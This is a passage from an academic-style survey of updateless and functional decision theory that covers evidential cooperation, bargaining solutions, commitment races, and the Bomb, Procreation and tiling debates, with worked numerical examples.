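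The restriction also makes it possible to measure how much an act in one situation influences what happens in another. If the probability of the agent's situation is much greater than the influence of its act on earlier events, the agent can mostly attend to the situation it is in. Otherwise it may have to defer to what its earlier self would have wanted. An agent outgrows its early mistakes if it has to defer less and less often over time.

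Lizard World is dangerous because the agent's acts seem to keep mattering there, however much it learns about Earth. The strictest version of the restriction excludes environments where its acts would keep mattering without limit. But the imaginary Bayesian in Demski's essay objects to any such limit on the prior, arguing that an agent that adopts it without evidence that reality has the same limit is merely choosing to be deluded.

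## Similar agents with different aims

Even an agent with the right prior needs to know what to maximise when it chooses for several agents. If they all want the same thing, this is easy. According to *udt as a nash equilibrium*, in any game where the players share one utility function, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to use UDT, and this gives them all the highest expected utility possible. Psy-Kosh's ten people, who all want to help the charity, are in this position. The argument doesn't extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best by defecting against a cooperator, which they can't both do.

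Twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma can still choose for both, because their positions are the same and "both cooperate" is better for each than "both defect". When aims differ, the meaning of "the same choice" isn't obvious. Suppose Alice cares about forests, Bob cares about orchestras, and each can fund either. They make the same choice in one sense if both fund forests, and in another if each funds their own favourite, but neither is a compromise. They can instead share a rule for reaching a compromise, which each applies from their own position.

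### Trade without contact

The most developed proposal of this kind is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld set out in 2017. The argument runs as follows:

1. The universe is probably vast or infinite, and contains many civilisations that can never affect one another.
2. Some of their inhabitants reason so much like people on Earth that a choice made here is evidence about choices made there.
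3. These agents have different goals, and many of them care about what happens elsewhere. Effort spent on one goal in one place often has diminishing returns, so they could all gain by working partly for each other's goals.
4. An agent that helps with the others' goals thereby gets evidence that they are helping with its own.

The agents can't communicate or enforce a deal, so the argument won't persuade a causal decision theorist. But it could change what altruists who accept it should work on. For example, someone who campaigns for their own values gets evidence that agents with other values are doing the same, and the campaigns may cancel out.

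Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* formalizes ECL as a bargaining problem, although the agents don't actually bargain. The model specifies the players, their possible acts, their utilities, and a *disagreement point*, which is what each player gets if there is no compromise. Treutlein usually assumes that a player's utility is the sum of separate contributions from every player's act. This assumption suits agents that can't affect one another, but it excludes anyone who cares about, say, average happiness across the universe.

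### Alice, Bob and fifteen units

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Let a be the amount Alice spends on Bob's goal and b the amount Bob spends on it. The rest goes to Alice's goal, and their utilities are

$$U_A = (10-a) + (5-b), \qquad U_B = \sqrt{2a} + \sqrt{2b}.$$

If each pursues only their own goal, a is 0 and b is 5, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Bob gains little from his last few units, but he would gain a lot from the first few units from Alice.

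If they apply the Nash bargaining solution, as Geometric UDT does, and measure gains from the disagreement point, both a and b come out at about 1.85:

- Alice gives up 1.85 and receives 3.15 from Bob, so she ends with about 11.31.
- Bob gets about 1.92 from what he still spends on his own goal and the same again from Alice's contribution, so he ends with about 3.84.

The compromise benefits Alice only if Bob does his part. If she gave up 1.85 and he kept everything, she would have 8.15, so she needs good reason to think that her choice is evidence about his.

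Each of them can work out their part by maximising the same sum, U_A + 1.92U_B. Treutlein proves more generally that if all the players maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If their weights differ, and each player's options form a smooth enough set, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

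To see why, suppose Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gives his own utility a weight of 2.5. She then spends 0.5 on his goal and he spends 3.125 on it, which gives her a utility of 11.375 and him 3.5. If each had spent half of the same total, she would still have got 11.375, but he would have got about 3.81.

### Agreeing on the weights

The theorem requires the weights to match but doesn't determine what they should be. Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance and adding them. Treutlein objects that this can make a player worse off than having no compromise. In a two-player example, the first player can give up 1 so that the second gains 3, but the second can't help the first more than it would have anyway. The two utility functions already have equal variance, so maximising their sum means making the sacrifice. The first player would get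 nothing in return, so it would not take part if it foresaw this.

The Nash solution leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. Treutlein also thinks that distant agents might arrive at it independently. It follows from a few plausible axioms, including that rescaling a player's utilities shouldn't change the outcome. Models in which players take turns making offers also lead to it, and its rule of maximising the product of the gains is simple enough that many civilisations might discover it early. Treutlein found over ten times as many papers about it on Google Scholar as about its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though Nash's fame and head start may explain some of the difference.

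This is fairly weak evidence about strangers in other parts of the universe, and Treutlein calls it a judgement of psychological plausibility. Dependency equilibria don't help narrow the choice, because they allow too many outcomes.

The possible gains also depend on how likely each agent thinks it is that others have different goals. Suppose there are two goals, and agents with either goal have equal resources. By Treutlein's formulas, the compromise increases each agent's expected utility by these amounts:

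| Probability that a distant agent has the other goal | Utility is the square root of resources | Utility is the logarithm of resources (a billion units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

ECL may face a difficulty here, because the more closely a distant agent resembles you, the better evidence your choice gives about its choice, but the more likely it also is to share your goals. If it does share them, the two of you have nothing to trade.

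Some agents may also prefer to cooperate in a smaller group. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 by working for themselves. Players 1 and 2 can each instead produce 2.5 for both of them, or 2 for all three. Player 3 can produce only 0.5 for each of the others. The Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so the player who contributes least gains most. But players 1 and 2 could each get 5 by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave player 3 out.

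A stable outcome does exist in that example, with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3. A further example has no stable outcome if players left out of a group pursue their own goals. The three players get 5, 5 and 15 when they work separately. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, which leaves the third with 5. A stable outcome would have to give the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, which is impossible.

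Treutlein proves that if utilities are separable, a stable outcome always exists when any group that breaks away must plan for the compromise among outsiders that would be worst for the group. Treutlein suggests basing the disagreement point on this assumption. Distant agents would then have to arrive independently at the same disagreement point and the same bargaining rule.

### A guard and an inmate

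Copies of one agent can face a similar problem if they find themselves in different positions. In June 2025, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* described a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a deterministic agent. After the copying, one becomes a guard and the other an inmate, at random. Each learns its own role, and they can't communicate. The inmate's payoff comes first:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
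|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under the published version of FDT, the guard sets only the node for "FDT, given that I am the guard". The inmate's act depends on a different node, "FDT, given that I am the inmate", and neither node is downstream of the other. So the guard treats the inmate's choice as fixed and defects. The inmate does the same, and they get 0 and −1.

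An agent choosing a policy before it knew its role would compare each policy's average payoff over the two roles. The average is 3.5 for cooperating in both roles, −0.5 for defecting in both, and 0.5 for cooperating in only one. An agent that expected to play this game would therefore want to stop following FDT and choose by policy, as UDT does. This is embarrassing for Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticise CDT because agents who follow it would want to replace it.

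FDT's intervention cuts the arrows leading into the node it sets. Even if both nodes depend on some deeper computation that the copies share, as a defender might say, the intervention doesn't change that computation, so it doesn't change the other copy's choice either.

A reader gave a better reply, pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. That version cooperates. The essay's author accepted this and now criticizes only the formula in the paper. Dai had found much the same fault in UDT 1.0 and corrected it the same way.

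Choosing by policy works here because both copies come from one agent, which didn't know which role it would have and could choose for both. Two agents with separate origins have no such common starting point, so each can choose the policy that is best by its own prior and for its own aims, and these policies may conflict.

### Commitment races

Chicken shows how such a clash can arise. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve:

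| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent dares** | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best to swerve if the other dares and to dare if the other swerves. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, and the first gets 3. But both drivers can reason this way, and if both throw away theirs, they crash.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts will often face this temptation. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

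A commitment can come first in the order of reasoning even if it is made later in time. Suppose one agent works out that another will always dare, and so decides to swerve. The other agent's commitment came first in this sense, even if that agent won't exist for another century. The agent that swerved lost its advantage by thinking about its opponent, so it had a reason to commit before thinking very hard. Each agent would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier than the other.

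Adopting an updateless theory amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so the same pressure applies to it. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

Agents can end up in conflict without being aggressive. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution would give as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of the largest gain it could make. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

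Alice and Bob could have the same problem. If we measure each player's largest possible gain by what that player would get if both worked only for them, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 10.96 and Bob about 4.02. If Alice insists on the 11.31 she gets from the Nash solution and Bob insists on his 4.02, no division of their resources can satisfy both. They fall back to 10 and 3.16, which is worse for both than either solution.

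### Fair offers and penalties for bullying

Optimists think that well-designed agents can avoid these races. On one proposal, an agent first tries to agree with its opponent on a fair joint policy. In Chicken, they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 1.5 to each. If the opponent has committed to daring instead, the agent doesn't simply give in. It dares often enough to make the commitment unprofitable. If it dares with probability z, the committed opponent expects

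$$3(1-z) - 10z = 3 - 13z,$$

which is less than 1.5 once z is above about 0.12. An opponent that foresees this does better to accept the coin toss. The agent can then safely learn all it likes about its opponent, because learning of a commitment doesn't make it swerve.

Yudkowsky similarly denies that an updateless agent needs to avoid information, since it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says that the earlier self still has to decide which acts should depend on which information. An agent that responds to what its opponent does can avoid a crash but is open to exploitation, while one that doesn't is harder to exploit but may crash. Agents with different priors may decide this differently and adopt policies that clash.

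The penalty for bullying has the same weakness. It works if the opponent has a similar idea of fairness and responds to the incentive. But the opponent may have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. And if it has already committed and won't change, daring with probability 0.12 lowers the agent's average payoff by 1.2 and gains it nothing in that encounter.

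Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of oneself. More capable agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued instead that an agent can resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author no longer claimed that the proposal would prevent the race, only that it might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

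### No best policy against every opponent

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, traces the trouble to a UDT agent wanting both the option of moving first in every game and knowledge of how everyone else will respond to its policy. The agent can have both against an opponent that simply makes the best reply to whatever it sees, but two UDT agents can't both have them. Each is under pressure to choose sooner, with less information, while facing the harder task of choosing a whole policy. Setting aside what it knows helps one agent coordinate with itself because it has a single prior to return to, but different agents that do this have no reason to arrive at the same prior.

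No program is best against every opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and readers of Demski's essay see the same limit in other games. If a game has more than one equilibrium and players aim for different ones, the best policy depends on which opponents a player meets. Suppose a share c of the drivers in a population always dare, and the rest always swerve. A newcomer that commits to daring expects a payoff of 3(1 − c) − 10c, and one that always swerves expects 1 − c. Committing to dare is therefore better only if fewer than a sixth of the drivers already do so.

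Demski agrees that no strategy works well whatever the others do, but doesn't think this is the whole difficulty. An agent alone in an unknown environment also has no policy that is best in every environment, yet decision theory gives a satisfying account of which policy is best given the agent's uncertainty. Demski wants an equally satisfying account for games, in which reasoning about other agents is a case of reasoning about the world. An agent could start by assigning probabilities to its opponents' policies, but those opponents may be choosing their policies by trying to predict the agent's.

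Some researchers therefore look for ways to limit the damage when agents fail to coordinate. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the choice between equilibria "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem", and studies *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to a game that make the players better off however they would have played it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. In Chicken, for example, the drivers might agree in advance that if both dare, their cars will brake at the last moment, so each loses 2 instead of 10. They don't have to agree on who should swerve. The agreement makes both better off only if they play the new game much as they would have played the old one, since a driver with less to fear from a collision may dare more often.

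## Whether better results make a choice rational

The main argument for FDT and UDT is that agents that follow these theories get more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both usually get $1,000. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) calls this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a question that the causal theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined critics asking them.

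Evidential theorists can make the same argument against CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want a single theory on which it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently do both. In each problem, something the agent can't affect determines whether the agent gets $1,000,000, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000.

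Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining that someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take one box, made before the prediction, and one not to smoke, made before any cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first because it makes the million more likely, and rejects the second because it doesn't prevent cancer. So the two problems differ even by the agent's own standards. But a causal theorist can grant this and still take both boxes, because the early commitment influences the prediction and the later choice of boxes doesn't.

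### Fair problems

Causal theorists usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. If someone pays people for choosing badly, people who choose badly will get rich, but that doesn't make their choices rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems work like this. For example, a predictor could reward agents that follow "alphabetical decision theory", which always takes the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, and punish everyone else, but that would be no reason to adopt the theory. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. The alphabet problem is unfair because the predictor responds to how agents decide. In Newcomb's problem, which is fair, the predictor responds only to what they will choose, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. Yudkowsky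 and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but the FDT agent is always punished, while agents that follow other theories may not be. It seems fairer to test a CDT agent against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

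Even in a fair problem, people can disagree about who does better. Take the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the agent takes both boxes if the second is empty. Here is what each response to a full box is worth:

| Response to a full box | Before the predictor fills it | With the million in view |
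|---|---|---|
| **Take only that box** | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both** | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares judge by the first column. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that an agent who can see inside the box does better by following CDT, whether the box is full or empty. FDT agents are richer on average because they more often find the box full. Defenders of FDT think this is what matters, since the agent's own way of deciding produced the better opportunity. Schwarz agrees that counting such effects can make sense, but not that they make it rational to leave $1,000 behind.

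EDT agents also take both transparent boxes, so Gibbard and Harper could ask evidential theorists the question about riches too. Meacham adds a case from Frank Arntzenius in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. Given either prediction, betting on the Red Sox has the better payoff, so an EDT agent always bets on them. It can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a total loss of $7. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. Someone who chose a betting policy before hearing the predictor would also bet on the Yankees.

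### Acts and dispositions

A useful disposition can lead to acts that are not useful. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which people should follow when they decide. Checkmate decides who wins at chess, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness for acts, whereas most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about results concern decision procedures.

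MacAskill's alternative is *global CDT*, which judges acts, characters, rules and anything else by their causal consequences. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because others can recognise cooperators and choose to deal with them. The best decision procedure also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, MacAskill would hope that his daughter followed something else.

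Schwarz similarly imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. The engineer could change what the agent cares about instead of changing its decision theory. Suppose that an agent facing the payoffs in the twin table values its twin's payoff as much as its own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 3. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. A CDT agent with these values therefore cooperates. A proud CDT agent may likewise refuse to pay a blackmailer. Changing what agents care about is a good answer to what the engineer should build, and it might explain why evolution produced people who cooperate. But it doesn't settle what a selfish twin should do, and Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks almost never arises in a world like ours.

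Demski replies to MacAskill that separating the levels only makes the difficulty clearer. Agents that follow CDT or EDT would often choose a different procedure for their later decisions if they could.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's strongest case against FDT, the better policy requires a terrible act. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left costs nothing, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left because she predicted that it would take Right. She explained this in a note. Only one in a trillion trillion of her predictions is wrong. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later prediction.

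Dai points out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left. A real agent that finds a bomb there then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and it should take Right by UDT as well. The case works as MacAskill intends only if the prediction is about what the agent does on seeing the bomb. Suppose that it is, that the agent always takes Left when Left is empty, and that burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars:

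| Response to seeing the bomb | Expected loss beforehand | Loss with the bomb in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Left** | D/10²⁴ | D |
| **Take Right** | Just under $100 | $100 |

Beforehand, taking Left is the better policy unless D is above about $10²⁶. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a trillion trillion dollars, the policy's expected loss would be only $1. Once the agent sees the bomb, taking Right is better by D − $100. An agent following FDT takes Left and burns, while agents following CDT or EDT pay the $100.

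MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle. He adds that one could write a similar principle for agents that are almost certain.

Defenders reject the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Stuart Armstrong notes that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem violates it too. Another commenter, Vaniver, describes a coin toss on which a predictor bets $2 against the agent's $1, but the predictor pays only if she predicts that the agent would pay after losing. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. An agent that accepts Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so it can't benefit from the bet.

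Demski compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and complains about having lost. On this view, anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and should judge them by how well they do under that process. Given the story's numbers, almost no agents that would take Left see a bomb.

MacAskill objects that going by prior expectations would be absurd in ordinary cases. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and preferred hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich case, but the comparison with a gambler is less convincing. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still pay $100 to walk away. The agent is more like a gambler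 who could refuse to pay, and the two sides disagree about whether such a gambler should pay.

The extreme numbers may also distort people's judgement. Most people would hesitate to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. One reader therefore suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making prediction errors more common. With a 5% error rate, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of $50, and the policy of taking Right on seeing the fine has an expected loss of $95. An agent that sees the fine still saves $900 by taking Right, so the conflict remains, but taking Left no longer seems insane.

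### Procreation

The defence of FDT's recommendation in Bomb relies on the agent's own policy having improved its prospects. That defence is unavailable in Schwarz's Procreation case. Someone is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the son would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all.

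Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 40 and never existing 0, and that his father certainly used the same decision function. It is then worth 40 to him for the function to return "have a child" and 0 for it to return "have none". If he follows FDT, he has the child. If he follows CDT, he treats his existence as settled, has no child and gets 100.

The fairness condition suggests the reply that the outcome depends on the father's choice as well as the son's, and that the CDT son is happy only because an FDT father accepted misery. Demski's question about how agents come to be in the problem also matters, because if every father followed the same theory as his son, CDT fathers would have no children and there would be no CDT sons to compare with FDT sons.

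This weakens Schwarz's claim that CDT agents do better, but it doesn't make the advice attractive. The son already exists, and his choice can't have caused that. An engineer designing only the son would make him follow CDT, because the son's design has no effect on the father. So the benefits of the agent's own disposition can't justify FDT in this case. The son has to care about what every instance of the function does, including one that acted before he was born.

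### The ability to bind oneself

Another defence of the standard theories is that their bad results come from the agent's inability to commit itself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne illustrate this with *Satan's Apple*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many, so she takes each one and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could commit herself, she would take the first hundred pieces and stop, which would give her almost 1.

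Arntzenius and his co-authors don't blame the decision theory for Eve's loss. Meacham calls their position the *Binding Principle*. It holds that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. The principle would help EDT more than CDT. Before seeing inside the transparent boxes, an EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to taking only one. But if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, a CDT agent could never influence it, so it would take both boxes even if it could bind itself.

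Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, with more options. The fact that Eve would have done well in another situation doesn't excuse a theory whose advice leads to her ruin in this one. Other theories do better without giving her new powers. Under Meacham's example, *committal decision theory*, agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, judged by their initial beliefs and values. It is close to UDT and has the same difficulty about which initial beliefs to use. It can also give bad advice to people with weak wills. It implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there, because the best plan is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once she arrives.

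### Four routes to updateless behaviour

UDT and committal decision theory recommend similar acts, but an agent that starts out with CDT or EDT needs a reason to adopt either. There are at least four possible reasons, and they don't all lead to the same theory:

- **Advance commitment.** An agent sees that it will sometimes wish it had committed itself, so it resolves now to keep every commitment it would have made now. What it resolves to do depends on its present theory.
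- **Caring about other possible worlds.** An agent may care what happens in a world where the coin landed the other way, perhaps because it thinks that world exists too.
- **Self-locating uncertainty.** An agent may think that it could be a predictor's simulation, and act for the benefit of the real agent.
- **Rejecting the alternatives.** An agent may give up CDT because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT because it pays in response to the letter about termites. It may also distrust all probabilities about which copy it is, and conclude that only UDT is left.

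The differences are clearest for an agent that had no chance to commit. Suppose it first hears of a counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails, or that the bet is on a digit of pi it has always known. Here is whether it pays:

| Route | Coin toss | Known digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| **Advance commitment** | No | No |
| **Caring about other worlds** | Yes, if it cares enough about the heads world | Only if it also cares about mathematically impossible worlds |
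| **Self-locating uncertainty** | Yes, if it may be a simulation and cares about the real agent | Only if what it takes to be the digit may be false |
| **Rejecting the alternatives** | Yes | Depends on how much mathematics it sets aside |

An agent that starts from ordinary causal or evidential reasoning can therefore accept much of what UDT recommends without reaching its most extreme conclusions. But it probably has to abandon its earlier theory altogether to set aside a mathematical fact it has known from the start. If it does, it has to find a prior without using that theory's standards.

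### Endorsing one's own later choices

The strongest support for policy choice may come from what agents think of their own future decisions. An EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes expects $11,000 if it stays as it is and $990,010 if it binds itself to take only one box, so it would pay up to $979,010 to change. If it can rewrite itself, it will stop being an EDT agent, at least for this problem.

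A theory doesn't have to recommend itself in every situation. As Meacham notes, an agent may have good reason not to trust its later choices if it expects to forget evidence, change its values or fail to follow the theory. But EDT and CDT can fail to recommend themselves even when the agent expects none of these problems.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for conditions under which an agent has no wish to modify itself. A property of an agent *tiles* if agents with that property have no motive to remove it. Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once:

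1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, because the agent can simply act as its modified self would have.
3. Assume that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. The two policies are then worth the same.
4. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Step 3 is a fairness condition, so the theorem can't show that UDT is best in problems where fairness is in dispute. The result is also easy to get because a UDT 1.1 agent makes only one real decision. A realistic agent has to trust later choices that it can't yet predict. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it chooses each response separately, but Demski and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove a similar theorem for it:

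- Each self-modification changes only one response and doesn't lead to others.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as already having it.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0.
- The agent is sure that the best response to one observation, judged alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses to two observations.
- The agent expects its later self to do at least as well as the best responses it could specify now.

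The fourth assumption excludes the coordination problems that led Dai to revise UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues compare the fifth to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They regard the theorems as preliminary and don't yet have a version for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. Self-endorsement also can't show that a theory is uniquely correct. Demski accepts that FDT may not be the only theory that endorses itself, if it does so at all.

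A related approach is to check whether an agent could face the problem with accurate beliefs. The smoking lesion fails this test for a population of CDT agents. They would all smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion among them. A CDT agent that believes in the correlation must be wrong about either the statistics or whether they apply to it, so critics can't hold its choice against CDT.

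There are two ways to define accurate beliefs, or *calibration*. Under *observation calibration*, an agent's probabilities after an observation must match the true probabilities given that observation. The transparent boxes problem meets this condition, even though the predictor has to consider what the agent would do on seeing a million that may not be there. If one judges agents by their average results in problems that meet this condition, UDT is optimal. Under *subjective-state calibration*, the agent's beliefs must also be right on average across the occasions when a predictor only imagines the agent. An agent that seems to see a million must then allow that it may itself be imaginary. This gives an agent that updates a reason to take one box, much as the simulation argument does.

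Observation calibration seems to permit more problems, which favours UDT. But UDT needs a prior, and the problem doesn't specify one. UDT therefore provides a best procedure for each calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is best in all of them. Real agents are also often badly mistaken about their circumstances. Lewis thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, including those that don't fully know themselves, so he would have had no reason to discard problems just because they fail a calibration test.

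One can also argue against MacAskill's separation of acts from dispositions. Decisions belong to a single agent because they serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. However, this argument doesn't always favour UDT. An agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world, whichever world that turns out to be, could refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging without working against its own purposes.

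### Theories of commitment

A proposal from July 2026 would keep both sides' main claims by treating FDT and UDT as theories of commitment that don't compete with CDT and EDT. Decision theories would cover which act is rational now, and commitment theories would cover what it would have been good to commit to earlier. As early as it can, the agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to, even in situations it never foresaw. It then pays the driver in the hitchhiker problem and takes Left in Bomb. Because it takes Left out of loyalty to its earlier self, nobody has to call burning to death the rational choice.

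This proposal would remove much of the dispute over the word "rational". Causal theorists already accept that making commitments can lead to better results, and defenders of UDT could keep most of their recommendations. But under this proposal, an agent that never made the general commitment and now sees the bomb has no reason to make it, whereas under UDT it should still take Left. People may be unable to keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake, and a good predictor would foresee that they would break it. Like UDT, the commitment has no definite content until someone chooses a prior.

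The disagreement about similar agents would remain too. A selfish CDT agent that makes the general commitment today will commit to cooperating with any copies made of it tomorrow, because its commitment will shape what they do, but not with a twin that separated from it yesterday, since nothing it does now can affect that twin. An EDT agent that expects the twin to reason as it does will commit to cooperating with both.
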